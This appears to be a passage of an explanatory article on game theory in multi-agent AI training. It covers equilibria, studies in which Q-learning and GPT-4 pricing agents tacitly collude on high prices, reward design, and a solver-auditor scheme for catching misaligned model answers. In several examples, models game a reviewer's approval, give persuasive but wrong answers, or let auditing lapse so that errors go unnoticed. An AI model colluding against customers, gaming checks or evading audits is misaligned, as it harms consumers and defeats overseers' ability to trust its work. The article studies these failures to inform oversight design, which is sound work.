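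*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the result to games with changing states. The version that Fudenberg and Yamamoto build on requires the game to be irreducible, meaning no single player can prevent play from eventually getting from any state to any other. The current state then has little effect on what patient players can achieve in the long run. The game in which a killed stag leaves the forest bare for a day fails this condition, because one hunter who sticks to hares can keep the forest stocked forever. Without irreducibility, a single deviation can permanently change which payoffs are possible, and the set of equilibria may be quite different.

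The folk theorem implies that agents who converge to an equilibrium of such a game could receive almost any payoff, including a very poor one. Making the agents more patient adds equilibria without removing the bad ones. Restricting them to stationary policies does not always help either. These policies cannot react to the previous round in a one-state game, but they can if the state records that round's actions.

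*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated two sellers that repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each seller could condition its price on both sellers' prices in the previous period, which gives 225 possible states. The sellers used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each state and updates the estimates by trial and error. They could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. A session ended when both sellers' preferred prices in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

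The sellers' average profit was 70% to 90% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium profit to the monopoly profit, depending on the learning settings. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut too, and prices then gradually returned to their old level. The extra profit nearly vanished when sellers put little weight on future profit or had no memory, as expected if the threat of retaliation held prices up. At the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, about half the sessions ended with each seller playing a best response to the other along the path of play. By their measure, sellers lost on average only 0.2% of their payoff by not playing a best response.

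Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices in 1,024 pairs of sellers but reached a different conclusion about whether the sellers were in equilibrium. They froze each seller's policy and computed the other's exact best response. At least one seller could gain by changing policy in all but one pair, so only that pair was in equilibrium. The average gain per seller was 17.5%. A price cut lasting one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the earlier finding. The gains came from longer plans that took the rival's reactions into account.

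Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the disagreement to the earlier check, which they read as testing only one-step changes followed by a return to the seller's old policy. They also found that a seller usually cut its price after its rival raised one, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy for discouraging undercutting. When they paired frozen sellers from different training runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Most of their sellers trained for a fixed period, but in five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, a best response still gained 10.4% on average.

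This evidence suggests that most of these sellers failed to find a profitable deviation before they stopped exploring. In that case, the folk theorem describes what patient sellers could sustain, while the experiments mostly show sellers failing to converge to equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers stay at high prices once experimentation ends, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge.

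Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 sellers told to maximise long-run profit charged more than the competitive price within 300 periods. Sellers whose prompt repeated the importance of profitability earned close to monopoly profits, while those whose prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more charged less. Both groups had the same goal in the same market, so the outcome depended on wording that most users would consider harmless. Replacing a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars also raised its prices. The main result held for the newer GPT-5.2 as well.

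Fish and colleagues found pricing patterns consistent with reward and punishment. This is weaker evidence of an equilibrium than showing that neither seller could gain by deviating. Such coordination may also be harder to maintain when the sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences in patience undermine it, because the less patient seller has more to gain from an immediate price cut.

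### The wrong rewards

Competition between two sellers can be a prisoner's dilemma in which cutting the price counts as defection. Both sellers would earn more if they kept prices high, but the equilibrium with low prices is best for their customers. Customers are not players in this game, so the sellers' rewards leave out customers' losses from high prices. The low-price equilibrium would therefore count as inefficient under a price of anarchy computed from profits.

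Rewards can also fail to reflect the designer's goal even when the game doesn't directly harm anyone outside it. Suppose a writer model and a reviewer model each receive a reward of 1 when the reviewer approves an answer, and checking that the answer is correct reduces the writer's reward by 0.1. The reviewer always gets a higher reward by approving, and once approval is certain, the writer gets a higher reward by not checking. The only equilibrium is therefore for the writer to check nothing and the reviewer to approve everything.

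The two models earn a total of 2, the most this game allows, so the price of anarchy is 1. The equilibrium is unique and Pareto optimal, and it would be easy to learn, but it is a bad outcome for a designer who wanted correct answers. The rewards make this the only equilibrium, so no method of learning or selection can fix the problem.

### Zero-sum games and shared rewards

Two-player zero-sum games avoid one of these problems because, as Nash observed, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff. To see why, let U be player 1's payoff, so that player 2 receives −U, and let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. Then

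U(x, y) ≥ U(x′, y) ≥ U(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because x is a best response to y. The second holds because y′ is a best response to x′, so switching from y′ to y cannot lower player 1's payoff. Swapping the two equilibria gives the opposite inequalities, so the payoffs are equal. The same argument works for the values of a discounted stochastic game from each starting state.

Two outcomes can give the players the same payoffs but differ for other people. Suppose two news channels compete for 100 viewers, and each chooses either accurate or sensational reporting. If both make the same choice, each gets 50 viewers. If only one is sensational, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Subtracting 50 from each channel's audience makes the game zero-sum. The only equilibrium is for both to be sensational, which gives each channel 50 viewers, the same as if both were accurate. We therefore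 can't tell from the value of the game whether the public gets accurate news.

If sensational reports had no advantage and the channels always split the audience equally, every combination of choices would be an equilibrium and equally good for the channels, though some would be worse for the public. The guarantee also doesn't extend to three players, because any two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, becomes zero-sum if we add an idle third player who receives the negative of the other two players' total payoff.

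Giving all players the same reward removes the conflict between them. The joint outcome with the highest reward is always an equilibrium, since nobody can improve on the maximum, so the price of stability is 1. Poor equilibria can remain, however. Suppose two players each receive 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing B is a strict equilibrium, although it gives them only a tenth of the best payoff. A mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/11, gives them even less, about 0.91 each on average.

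In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human observes it, so the robot has to infer it from what it sees. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions that includes the true one. A convergence theorem for a general version of this game, in which neither player needs to observe the other's actions directly, requires two further assumptions.

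The first condition is that the human learns to act almost optimally. The expected gap between the best achievable value and the value of the human's policy must go to zero over time in every environment from a very large class, which includes environments containing the robot. The second condition, teachability, is that if the robot's mistakes about rewards keep making it misjudge the value of some policy by more than ε, the human must keep losing more than ε in value by failing to teach it. This requires the human and robot to have enough time left for teaching to be worthwhile.

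Under these assumptions, a robot can use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis about its environment from its current beliefs and acting optimally for that hypothesis. The robot becomes nearly optimal by its own estimate of the reward. The human's losses go to zero, so by teachability the robot's errors about the reward also go to zero. The robot is then also nearly optimal for the true reward, and the probability that the pair is at an ε-Nash equilibrium goes to 1 for every ε above zero.

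Both assumptions are strong. A person may not become nearly optimal in complicated environments, especially alongside a more capable robot. Teachability can also fail because the human has no way to convey the reward, the robot doesn't change its behaviour in response, or the improvement isn't worth the effort of teaching.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem does not establish that the equilibrium is good. Suppose the human and the robot play the game with payoffs 10 and 1, and both know the payoffs, so the robot has nothing left to learn about the reward. If both always choose B, neither can gain by switching alone. Their behavior satisfies the theorem's conclusion, but they earn a tenth of what they could.

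In the theorem, optimality is also relative to the situation the pair has already reached. If the robot destroys something valuable while learning, the pair's policies are then compared only with others that are still possible. The pair can therefore converge to an equilibrium, even the best one still available, after losing most of what the human wanted.

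## Choosing rewards so that the equilibria are good

A designer who dislikes a game's equilibria can change the game. Economists study this as the problem of implementation, in which a designer chooses the rules without knowing the players' preferences and wants a good outcome whatever those preferences are. The designer expresses this goal as a social choice rule, which lists the outcomes that count as optimal for each combination of preferences the players might have.

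Partial implementation requires at least one optimal equilibrium for every combination of preferences. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) defines full implementation, which requires that every optimal outcome arise in some equilibrium and that every equilibrium be optimal, so selection is no longer a problem. The one-day stag hunt achieves only partial implementation for a landowner who wants the largest catch, because hunting hare together is also an equilibrium.

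### Goals that rules can secure

Economists had already built games of this kind for particular goals. An account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Eric Maskin, Nobel Laureate* (2007) credits Groves and Ledyard, and Hurwicz and Schmeidler, with games in which every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. Maskin worked out, in general, which goals allow full implementation.

The central condition is monotonicity. Suppose a rule counts outcome *a* as optimal, and the players' preferences then change, but no player moves an outcome from level with or below *a* to above it. If the rule is monotonic, it must still count *a* as optimal.

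Full implementation is impossible without this condition. If a is the outcome of an equilibrium under the old preferences, then no player can get an outcome it ranks above a by changing strategy alone, and this is still true after the change in preferences. The same strategies are therefore still an equilibrium, so full implementation requires a to be optimal under the new preferences too.

Some natural goals are not monotonic. In the biblical story, King Solomon must decide which of two women is a baby's mother. The real mother would rather let her rival have the baby than see it die, while the impostor would rather see it die than let her rival have it. If Anna is the mother, giving her the baby is her first choice and Beth's last. If Beth is the mother, giving Anna the baby is still Anna's first choice but is now Beth's second. Because this outcome has not fallen in either woman's ranking,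 a monotonic rule that gives Anna the baby in the first case must also do so in the second. Solomon's goal is therefore not monotonic, and for these preferences there is no game whose Nash equilibria all give the baby to its mother.

Maximising the players' total payoff, the standard behind the price of anarchy, can fail in the same way. Suppose outcome a gives each of three players 3, while outcome b gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and the others nothing. If player 1's payoff from b rises to 10, b now has the larger total, but no player's ranking of the two outcomes has changed. Without payments or lotteries, no game can lead the players to a in the first case and b in the second.

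Maskin proved that monotonicity is sufficient for three or more players if the rule also satisfies a condition called no veto power. Under this condition, an outcome is optimal whenever all the players, or all but one, rank it first. The proof constructs a game. According to *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin-Williams Theorem*, each player in it announces everybody's preferences and an outcome. In the standard version, the players also name a whole number, and three rules decide the result:

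- If all the players make the same announcement, and the outcome is optimal for the preferences they announced, they get that outcome.
- If one player dissents, that player gets a different outcome only if it would be no improvement according to the preferences that the others attribute to the dissenter.
- In all other cases, the player who named the largest number chooses the outcome.

Suppose everybody announces the same false preferences and a bad outcome. By monotonicity, some player's true preferences must rank that outcome lower than their announced preferences do. That player can dissent and request an alternative that is no better for them under the announced preferences but better under their true ones. The contest over numbers eliminates bad equilibria in which players disagree, because any player who wants a different outcome can name a larger number. An equilibrium with disagreement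 is therefore possible only if all but at most one player already have their favourite outcome, and the no-veto-power condition ensures that such an outcome is optimal.

*Nash implementation without no-veto power* (Benoît and Ok, 2008) shows that the second condition is unnecessary if the game may include lotteries or awards. The game uses neither in equilibrium, since their only purpose is to give some player a reason to deviate from what would otherwise be a bad equilibrium.

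These theorems make strong assumptions about both the designer and the players. They assume that the designer can commit to any rules and deliver any outcome, and that the players know one another's preferences, act alone and play an equilibrium, even in a game with infinitely many actions. The designer does not know the players' preferences. In training, a designer who sets the rewards knows what each player is trained to pursue, but may be unable to tell whether an outcome is good.

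### Rewards that leave the equilibria alone

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often add rewards to speed up learning. For example, they might reward a football-playing agent for moving the ball forward as well as for scoring. Potential-based shaping is a standard way to do this. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to a player's reward whenever play moves from s to s′. Over a whole run of play, the discounted additions are

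[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Potential-based shaping adds to a player's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. In the discounted sum of these additions, every potential except the first cancels out. The player's total reward therefore changes by the same amount whatever the players do, and its best responses stay the same. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses this argument to prove that shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many players receive it. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proves a converse, that an added reward without this form changes the equilibria of at least some games.

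In the game where killing a stag leaves the forest bare for a day, with γ = 0.9, suppose the stocked forest has a potential of 10 and the bare forest a potential of 0. Shaping then subtracts 1 from each hunter's reward on a day when the forest stays stocked, subtracts 10 when a stag is killed, and adds 9 when the forest recovers. The value of always hunting hare falls from 30 to 20, and the value of always hunting stag together from about 21 to about 11. The gap is unchanged, so hunting stag together is still not an equilibrium. In a game with only one state, shaping adds the same constant to every reward.

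Shaping therefore can't remove a bad equilibrium or create a good one, but it can influence which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping a Q-learning agent has the same effect on its behaviour as setting its initial value estimates to the potentials. In a game with several equilibria, those initial estimates can determine which one the players learn.

Their experiment used two Q-learning agents. The first agent chose between a safe branch that gave a reward of 9 and a risky branch, where the agents got 10 for choosing the same action and −10 for choosing different ones. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate on the risky branch in 72% of runs. Potentials that favoured coordination raised this to 100%, and potentials that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to 0%. In the latter case, the agents took the safe branch instead of mismatching, because mismatching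 was not an equilibrium. They did learn to mismatch when they received bonuses that were not potential-based, including 30 for a mismatch.

The proofs assume that the potentials stay fixed throughout training, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*.

### Making the target the only equilibrium

To remove a bad equilibrium, the designer has to change the rewards so that some player gains by leaving it. Suppose the landowner in the one-day stag hunt fines hunters for every hare. With a fine of 2, a hare is worth only 1, but that is still better than the 0 from hunting stag alone. Hunting hare together therefore remains an equilibrium, and the hunters are worse off in it than they were without the fine. The fine makes the good equilibrium easier to reach, since stag is now the best response when the partner hunts it with a probability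 above 1/4 instead of 3/4. With a fine above 3, stag is better whatever the partner does. Hunting stag together is then the only equilibrium, and nobody pays the fine.

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, study how to change the rewards in two-player zero-sum stochastic games with a fixed number of steps. The designer picks a target policy for each player, which may be mixed, and a range for the value of the game. The designer then looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policies the unique equilibrium, with a value in that range, without changing the transition probabilities.

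In a game with one state and one step, the target is the unique equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold. Against the opponent's target strategy, all the actions a player uses must earn the same, and every unused action must earn strictly less. The payoffs of the used actions must also uniquely determine the mixing probabilities, which Wu and colleagues express by requiring a certain matrix to be invertible. If this third condition fails, one player can shift its probabilities slightly without giving either player a reason to change strategy, which produces another equilibrium.

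It follows that both players must use the same number of actions in the target. For example, suppose the target is for player 1 always to show heads while player 2 randomises. No rewards can make this the unique equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Player 2 would have to be indifferent between its actions, so it could change its probabilities a little while heads remained player 1's best choice, and the result would be another equilibrium.

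In a game with several states, the conditions must hold in every state at every step, with the value of later play included in the payoffs. Wu and colleagues prove that suitable rewards exist if and only if both players use the same number of actions as each other in each state at each step and the permitted range includes a value strictly between −Hb and Hb, where H is the number of steps and b is the largest reward allowed.

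The cost of changing a game's payoffs can be measured in two ways. A one-time cost adds up all the changes to the payoff table, while an ongoing cost counts a change each time the players reach the changed cell. Suppose a designer wants both players in matching pennies always to show heads. In the original game, player 2 wins 1 by showing tails against heads. If player 2 instead loses 1.5 there, which is worse than the 1 it loses by matching, then both players showing heads is the only equilibrium. The one-time cost is 2.5, but the ongoing cost is 0 because the players never reach the changed cell. A designer who also wants the game to be fair must change the payoff for two heads from 1 to 0, which adds an ongoing cost of 1 per round.

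The change to the rewards can be small even when the target is a mixed strategy. In the only equilibrium of a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors with fire and water, players choose fire and water with probability 1/3 each and the other actions with probability 1/9 each. Tripling the payoffs when fire meets water makes playing all five actions equally often the only equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm first solves the problem without the invertibility condition, which is hard to optimise over. It then adds a small random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, which makes the target equilibrium unique with probability 1. The designer can bring the cost as close to the minimum as they like. On a laptop, the algorithm took about ten seconds for games with 512 actions per player.

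Wu and colleagues expect no-regret learners to match the target on average over time, but when the target is mixed, the learners' current policies can keep circling it. The researchers leave general-sum games to future work.

For a deterministic target, general-sum games can be easier, because the designer can set each player's reward separately. The designer only has to penalise every non-target action in every state by more than a player could ever gain from it, as with the fine on hares. But the designer must know the right action in every state and see which action the player took. A designer with that much information could reward good behaviour directly and would have little need for a game.

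The designer must also think of every action in advance. If each hunter can steal a sheep worth 5 and the fine covers only hares, both will steal sheep. UK AISI lists robustness to such unforeseen actions as an open problem. It cites a result by Carroll that paying an agent a fixed share of the proceeds is optimal when the designer doesn't know what the agent can do. That result assumes that no action available to the agent could severely harm the designer, which UK AISI does not want to assume of advanced AI.

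### A solver and an auditor

If the designer cannot practically check every answer, another model can do some of the checking, but that model needs an incentive too. In the earlier example of a writer and a reviewer, the reviewer always earned more by approving. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the checker earns a reward for finding errors.

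A solver gives an aligned answer with probability p_align and a misaligned one otherwise. An auditor checks the answer with probability p_audit, and a check always reveals whether the answer is aligned. The solver receives r_M if the auditor catches a misaligned answer and r_A otherwise. A misaligned answer also gives the solver a gain Ω, for instance because training has rewarded answers that are persuasive but wrong. Every audit reduces the auditor's reward by r_audit. The auditor gains r_catch for catching a misaligned answer and loses a further r_fp for auditing an aligned one.

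Let r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.3, r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.1 and r_fp = 0.5. The solver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Auditor: audit | Auditor: don't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Solver: aligned | 1, −0.6 | 1, 0 |
| Solver: misaligned | −0.7, 0.9 | 1.3, 0 |

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the solver is aligned, the auditor stops auditing. The solver then does better with misaligned answers, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and auditing makes the solver prefer to be aligned.

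In a mixed equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between its two actions. An aligned answer earns the solver r_A, and a misaligned one earns r_A + Ω − p_audit(r_A − r_M) on average. These are equal when

p_audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M) = 0.3/2 = 0.15.

Not auditing earns the auditor nothing. Auditing earns (1 − p_align)r_catch − p_align r_fp − r_audit on average, which is zero when

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp) = 0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

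The solver's rewards therefore determine how often the auditor audits, and the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver is aligned. If the designer makes the solver's punishment harsher by lowering r_M to −2, the audit rate falls to 0.3/3 = 0.1, and the solver is still aligned only 60% of the time. The share of answers that are misaligned and escape an audit rises from 34% to 36%. To get more aligned answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, raising r_catch from 1 to 10 raises p_align to about 0.94.

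Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues note that laboratory experiments with people support only part of it. Harsher punishments led inspectors to inspect less, but offenders responded to them more than the equilibrium predicts.

The paradox disappears if the auditor commits to an audit rate in advance. At any fixed rate above 15%, the solver in the example does best by always being aligned. With r_M = −2, any rate above 10% is enough, so a harsher punishment means fewer audits are needed. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for applicants who may lie to obtain a benefit. In its model, the authority commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the authority. Even in that worst case, higher penalties or lower audit costs can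 only help the authority.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a way to build some of this commitment into training. A judge, which could be a person or a debate between models, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. In the example, with a perfect judge and a 20% share, the average penalty for a misaligned answer is at least 0.4, more than the 0.3 the solver gains from it. An unreliable judge weakens the deterrent because it also penalizes aligned answers. If the auditor flags nothing, and the judge condemns 90% of the misaligned answers it reviews and 20% of the aligned ones, misalignment raises the expected penalty by only 0.28, so the solver earns more by being misaligned.

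### Changing the rewards during training

In training, a reward is only a number, so the designer can freely make r_catch large. With r_catch at 100, the solver would be aligned more than 99% of the time in equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can place the mixed equilibrium anywhere in the range of possible probabilities. But they warn that the models may be unable to represent this equilibrium, and that it is generally not a stable attractor (a point that nearby policies move towards).

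In the example, the solver's payoff rises with p_align at a rate of 2p_audit − 0.3. This rate depends only on the auditor's behaviour, so the solver has no incentive to return to 0.6 in particular. If p_audit rises even slightly above 0.15, training makes the solver more aligned, even after p_align passes 0.6. The auditor then begins to audit less, and once p_audit falls below 0.15, the solver becomes less aligned, so the two circle the equilibrium.

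Audits take resources, so the designer would prefer a solver that is always aligned and an auditor that never needs to audit. This outcome isn't an equilibrium, because without audits the solver gains by being misaligned. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to keep the models near it. This relies on the models adjusting gradually rather than jumping straight to a best response.

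In this method, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, and measures how well they meet the designer's objective on separate problems. It then uses the result to pick the next set by Thompson sampling, giving older results less weight because the models keep changing.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, using a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for each role. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor writes one test meant to expose a bug, or abstains. The designer's objective gives 1 for a correct program that the auditor doesn't flag, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor misses. Benchmark tests determine whether each program is correct, so the experiment does not test random review by an unreliable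 judge.

Each run had 80 rounds, and each round trained the solver for 75 steps and then the auditor for 75. Agarwal and colleagues compared the adaptive method with three baselines. One trained only the solver, for the same total number of steps. The other two trained both models with fixed rewards. Of these, one used simple rewards of 0 or 1, and the other used the default set, from which the controller's other seven sets were derived.

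The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. On 200 validation problems with eight samples each, it fell from 62% to 29% with the adaptive rewards. It ended at 60% with the default rewards, 61% with the simple rewards and 62% with solver-only training, so the adaptive rewards gave a rate 52% lower than the best baseline. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 57% with the adaptive rewards and 84% with the simple ones, a relative reduction of 32%.

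Much of the improvement seems to come from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the adaptively trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed on 58% of the validation problems and 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems, close to the baselines' hallucination rates. The abstentions were well chosen, at least on the validation problems, where the solver's forced answers failed 86% of the time on problems it would otherwise have skipped. But a solver can also achieve a low hallucination rate by attempting very few problems. In another run, a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining did so on 97.5% of validation samples and had a hallucination rate of 1%.

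On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained models scored lower on the designer's objective than the original models. They also solved fewer problems overall than the models trained with simple rewards. The objective helps explain the low score. It gives more credit for a wrong program that the auditor catches than for an abstention, so abstaining can lower the score even when the solver's program would have been wrong.

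The default rewards led to the kind of failure that the theory shows can happen. By round 46, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and most errors went unnoticed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with too little reason to keep checking. However, the solver still got about 60% of validation samples wrong at the end, so errors were still common. The default rewards also subtracted 2 for an invalid test and added only 1 for catching an error, which could have made abstaining the safest choice for an auditor that often wrote faulty tests.

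It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. The controller used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly the same, between 0.26 and 0.28. None of the baselines switched between the sets at random, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing well from the benefit of variety. How often the rewards changed did seem to matter, since halving the number of changes and doubling the training between them improved the result, while doubling the number of changes worsened it.

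Most of the gain on the designer's objective came from the solver. The untrained pair scored −0.05 on the validation problems, while the final solver scored 0.18 with the untrained auditor and 0.21 with the final auditor. Each of the main results comes from a single training run, and Agarwal and colleagues do not prove that their method converges.

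## Why learning can miss an equilibrium that exists

Learning can move away from an equilibrium even in a simple game with only one. Suppose player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and player 2 pays player 1 the product xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Matching pennies behaves the same way near its equilibrium, because player 1's expected payoff is 4xy, where x and y are the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2.

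Player 1's payoff rises with x at a rate of y, and player 2's payoff rises with y at a rate of −x. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, they move to

x′ = x + ηy,  y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With a step size of η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01. The players spiral outwards, and after 100 steps they are about 1.64 times as far away as at the start. With smaller steps they still spiral outwards, but more slowly.

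In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure their gradients at the point they reach, and then apply those gradients from their original positions. Player 1 moves to

x′ = x + η(y − ηx) = (1 − η²)x + ηy,

and player 2's formula changes in the same way. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so 100 steps of size 0.1 shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its initial value. The term −η²x, which pulls player 1 back towards zero, comes from player 2's trial step. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list extragradient among several methods that provably converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

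In fictitious play, an older method, each player best responds to the frequencies of the other players' past actions. It converges in two-player zero-sum games, but sometimes very slowly. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, show that when each player has n actions, the error after t rounds may shrink only in proportion to t^(−1/n). With ten actions, cutting the error to a tenth can then take ten billion times as many rounds.

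Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play may not converge in general-sum games. In a game like his, two players each name 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 scores a point if the numbers match. Player 2 scores a point if its number is one higher than player 1's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. In the only equilibrium, each player names every number with probability 1/3 and scores 1/3 of a point per round on average.

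If both players start with 1, player 2 moves to 2, player 1 eventually follows, player 2 moves to 3, and so on in a cycle. A new number has to overtake an ever larger count to become the most played, so the runs of unchanged play get longer. The ratio between successive runs approaches the solution of r³ = r² + 1, about 1.47. A full cycle has six runs and takes about ten times as long as the previous one. The share of rounds in which a player has named a given number keeps moving between about 13% and 59%.

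This failure to converge is good for the players. One player or the other scores in every round, so together they earn 1 point per round instead of the average of 2/3 they would earn at the equilibrium.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

The players in this cycle also have almost no regret. Player 1 scores when player 2 names the number that player 2 has named most often so far. Player 1's total is therefore that number's count, minus about a point for each switch. Always naming the best single number would have earned player 1 the full count. Switches become increasingly rare, so the average regret goes to zero.

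No-regret methods guarantee that a player's average regret approaches zero against any opponents. An example is multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely the more it would have earned so far. If every player uses such a method, the record of their joint actions, treated as a probability distribution, becomes an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. If no player has an average regret above ε, no player could gain more than ε by leaving this distribution for one fixed action. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) states this result in a form that also covers other kinds of regret.

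Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false. Suppose a device draws rock, paper or scissors at random and both players play whatever it draws, so they always tie. A player who ignores the device and always plays the same action wins, ties and loses equally often, so no fixed action does better than following the device. But a player who sees that the device has drawn rock could win by playing paper. A stronger condition, no swap regret, rules out this example by also comparing a player's results with what it would have earned by playing a different action every time it played a given one. If all players have no swap regret, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by disobeying a recommendation after seeing it.

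In two-player zero-sum games, no regret is enough for the players' average strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium. Let ū be player 1's average payoff, and let x̄ and ȳ be the two average strategies. If each player's average regret is at most ε, then

max U(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε and min U(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε,

where the maximum is over player 1's strategies and the minimum is over player 2's. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by leaving (x̄, ȳ).

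The proof works because the same number ū measures both players' results. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs may depend on a correlation that disappears when we average each player's strategy separately. If the hunters in the one-day stag hunt use a shared coin toss to decide whether both hunt stag or both hunt hare, they have no regret and earn 3.5 each on average. Each hunts stag half the time. If they did so independently, they would earn 2.5 each, and either could gain 0.5 by always hunting hare.

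Even in zero-sum games, the average of the players' strategies can converge without last-iterate convergence, which is convergence of their current strategies. In the game with payoff xy, players who start at x = 1 and y = 0 complete a full turn around the equilibrium after 63 gradient steps. They are then 1.37 from the equilibrium, but the average of their positions so far is within 0.06 of it. With a fixed step size, the spiral keeps growing and the average would eventually move away too. Using steps that shrink over time on a bounded set of strategies prevents this and gives no regret.

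Milionis and colleagues review results showing that standard no-regret methods can diverge, cycle or behave chaotically in zero-sum games, even though the players' average strategies converge. In effectively all games, one large family of these methods, which includes multiplicative weights, is not even locally stable at equilibria where players randomise. These failures matter because a designer normally deploys the final policy rather than the average. To use the average, the designer could save many versions of each network and draw one at random before each game. Averaging the networks' weights would not generally have the same effect.

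Players with no regret can also reach many different outcomes. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters who always hunt hare have no regret. Brown and colleagues prove that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, some pair of no-regret algorithms converges to it. The algorithms follow a schedule that produces that equilibrium, and each switches to an ordinary no-regret method if the opponent departs from the schedule too often.

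### Learning without the other players' payoffs

A learning method is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoff functions, although the updates may depend on what the others do. Most multi-agent training is uncoupled because each network learns from its own rewards.

Under an uncoupled learning rule, each player's movement depends only on the current mixed strategies and that player's own payoff function. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind in continuous time converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with a unique equilibrium. The theorem counts a rule as converging only if small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially. It doesn't assume that players try to raise their payoffs, so replacing gradient ascent with another such rule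 does not guarantee convergence.

One of their examples is a game with three players in a ring. Each shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns 1 for showing tails when the next player shows heads, and aᵢ, a number close to 1, for showing heads when the next player shows tails. Matching earns nothing. If every aᵢ is 1, the only equilibrium is for every player to show heads with probability 1/2.

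In equilibrium, player 1 must leave player 3 indifferent, so player 1 shows heads with probability a₃/(1 + a₃), which depends only on player 3's payoffs. Suppose players 2 and 3 show heads with probability 1/2 and player 1 with probability 0.51. If a₃ were about 1.04, this would be the equilibrium, and a convergent rule would have to keep player 1 at 0.51. Player 1's own payoffs don't depend on a₃, so an uncoupled rule would also keep player 1 at 0.51 when a₃ is 1, even though the equilibrium probability is then 1/2.

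By the same argument, close to the equilibrium no player's deviation directly affects that player's own movement. The matrix describing movement near the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. For all small deviations to die out, every eigenvalue would need a negative real part, which is impossible. Hart and Mas-Colell show that every such rule fails on any family containing all games sufficiently close to this one, so the problem does not depend on a rare coincidence of payoffs.

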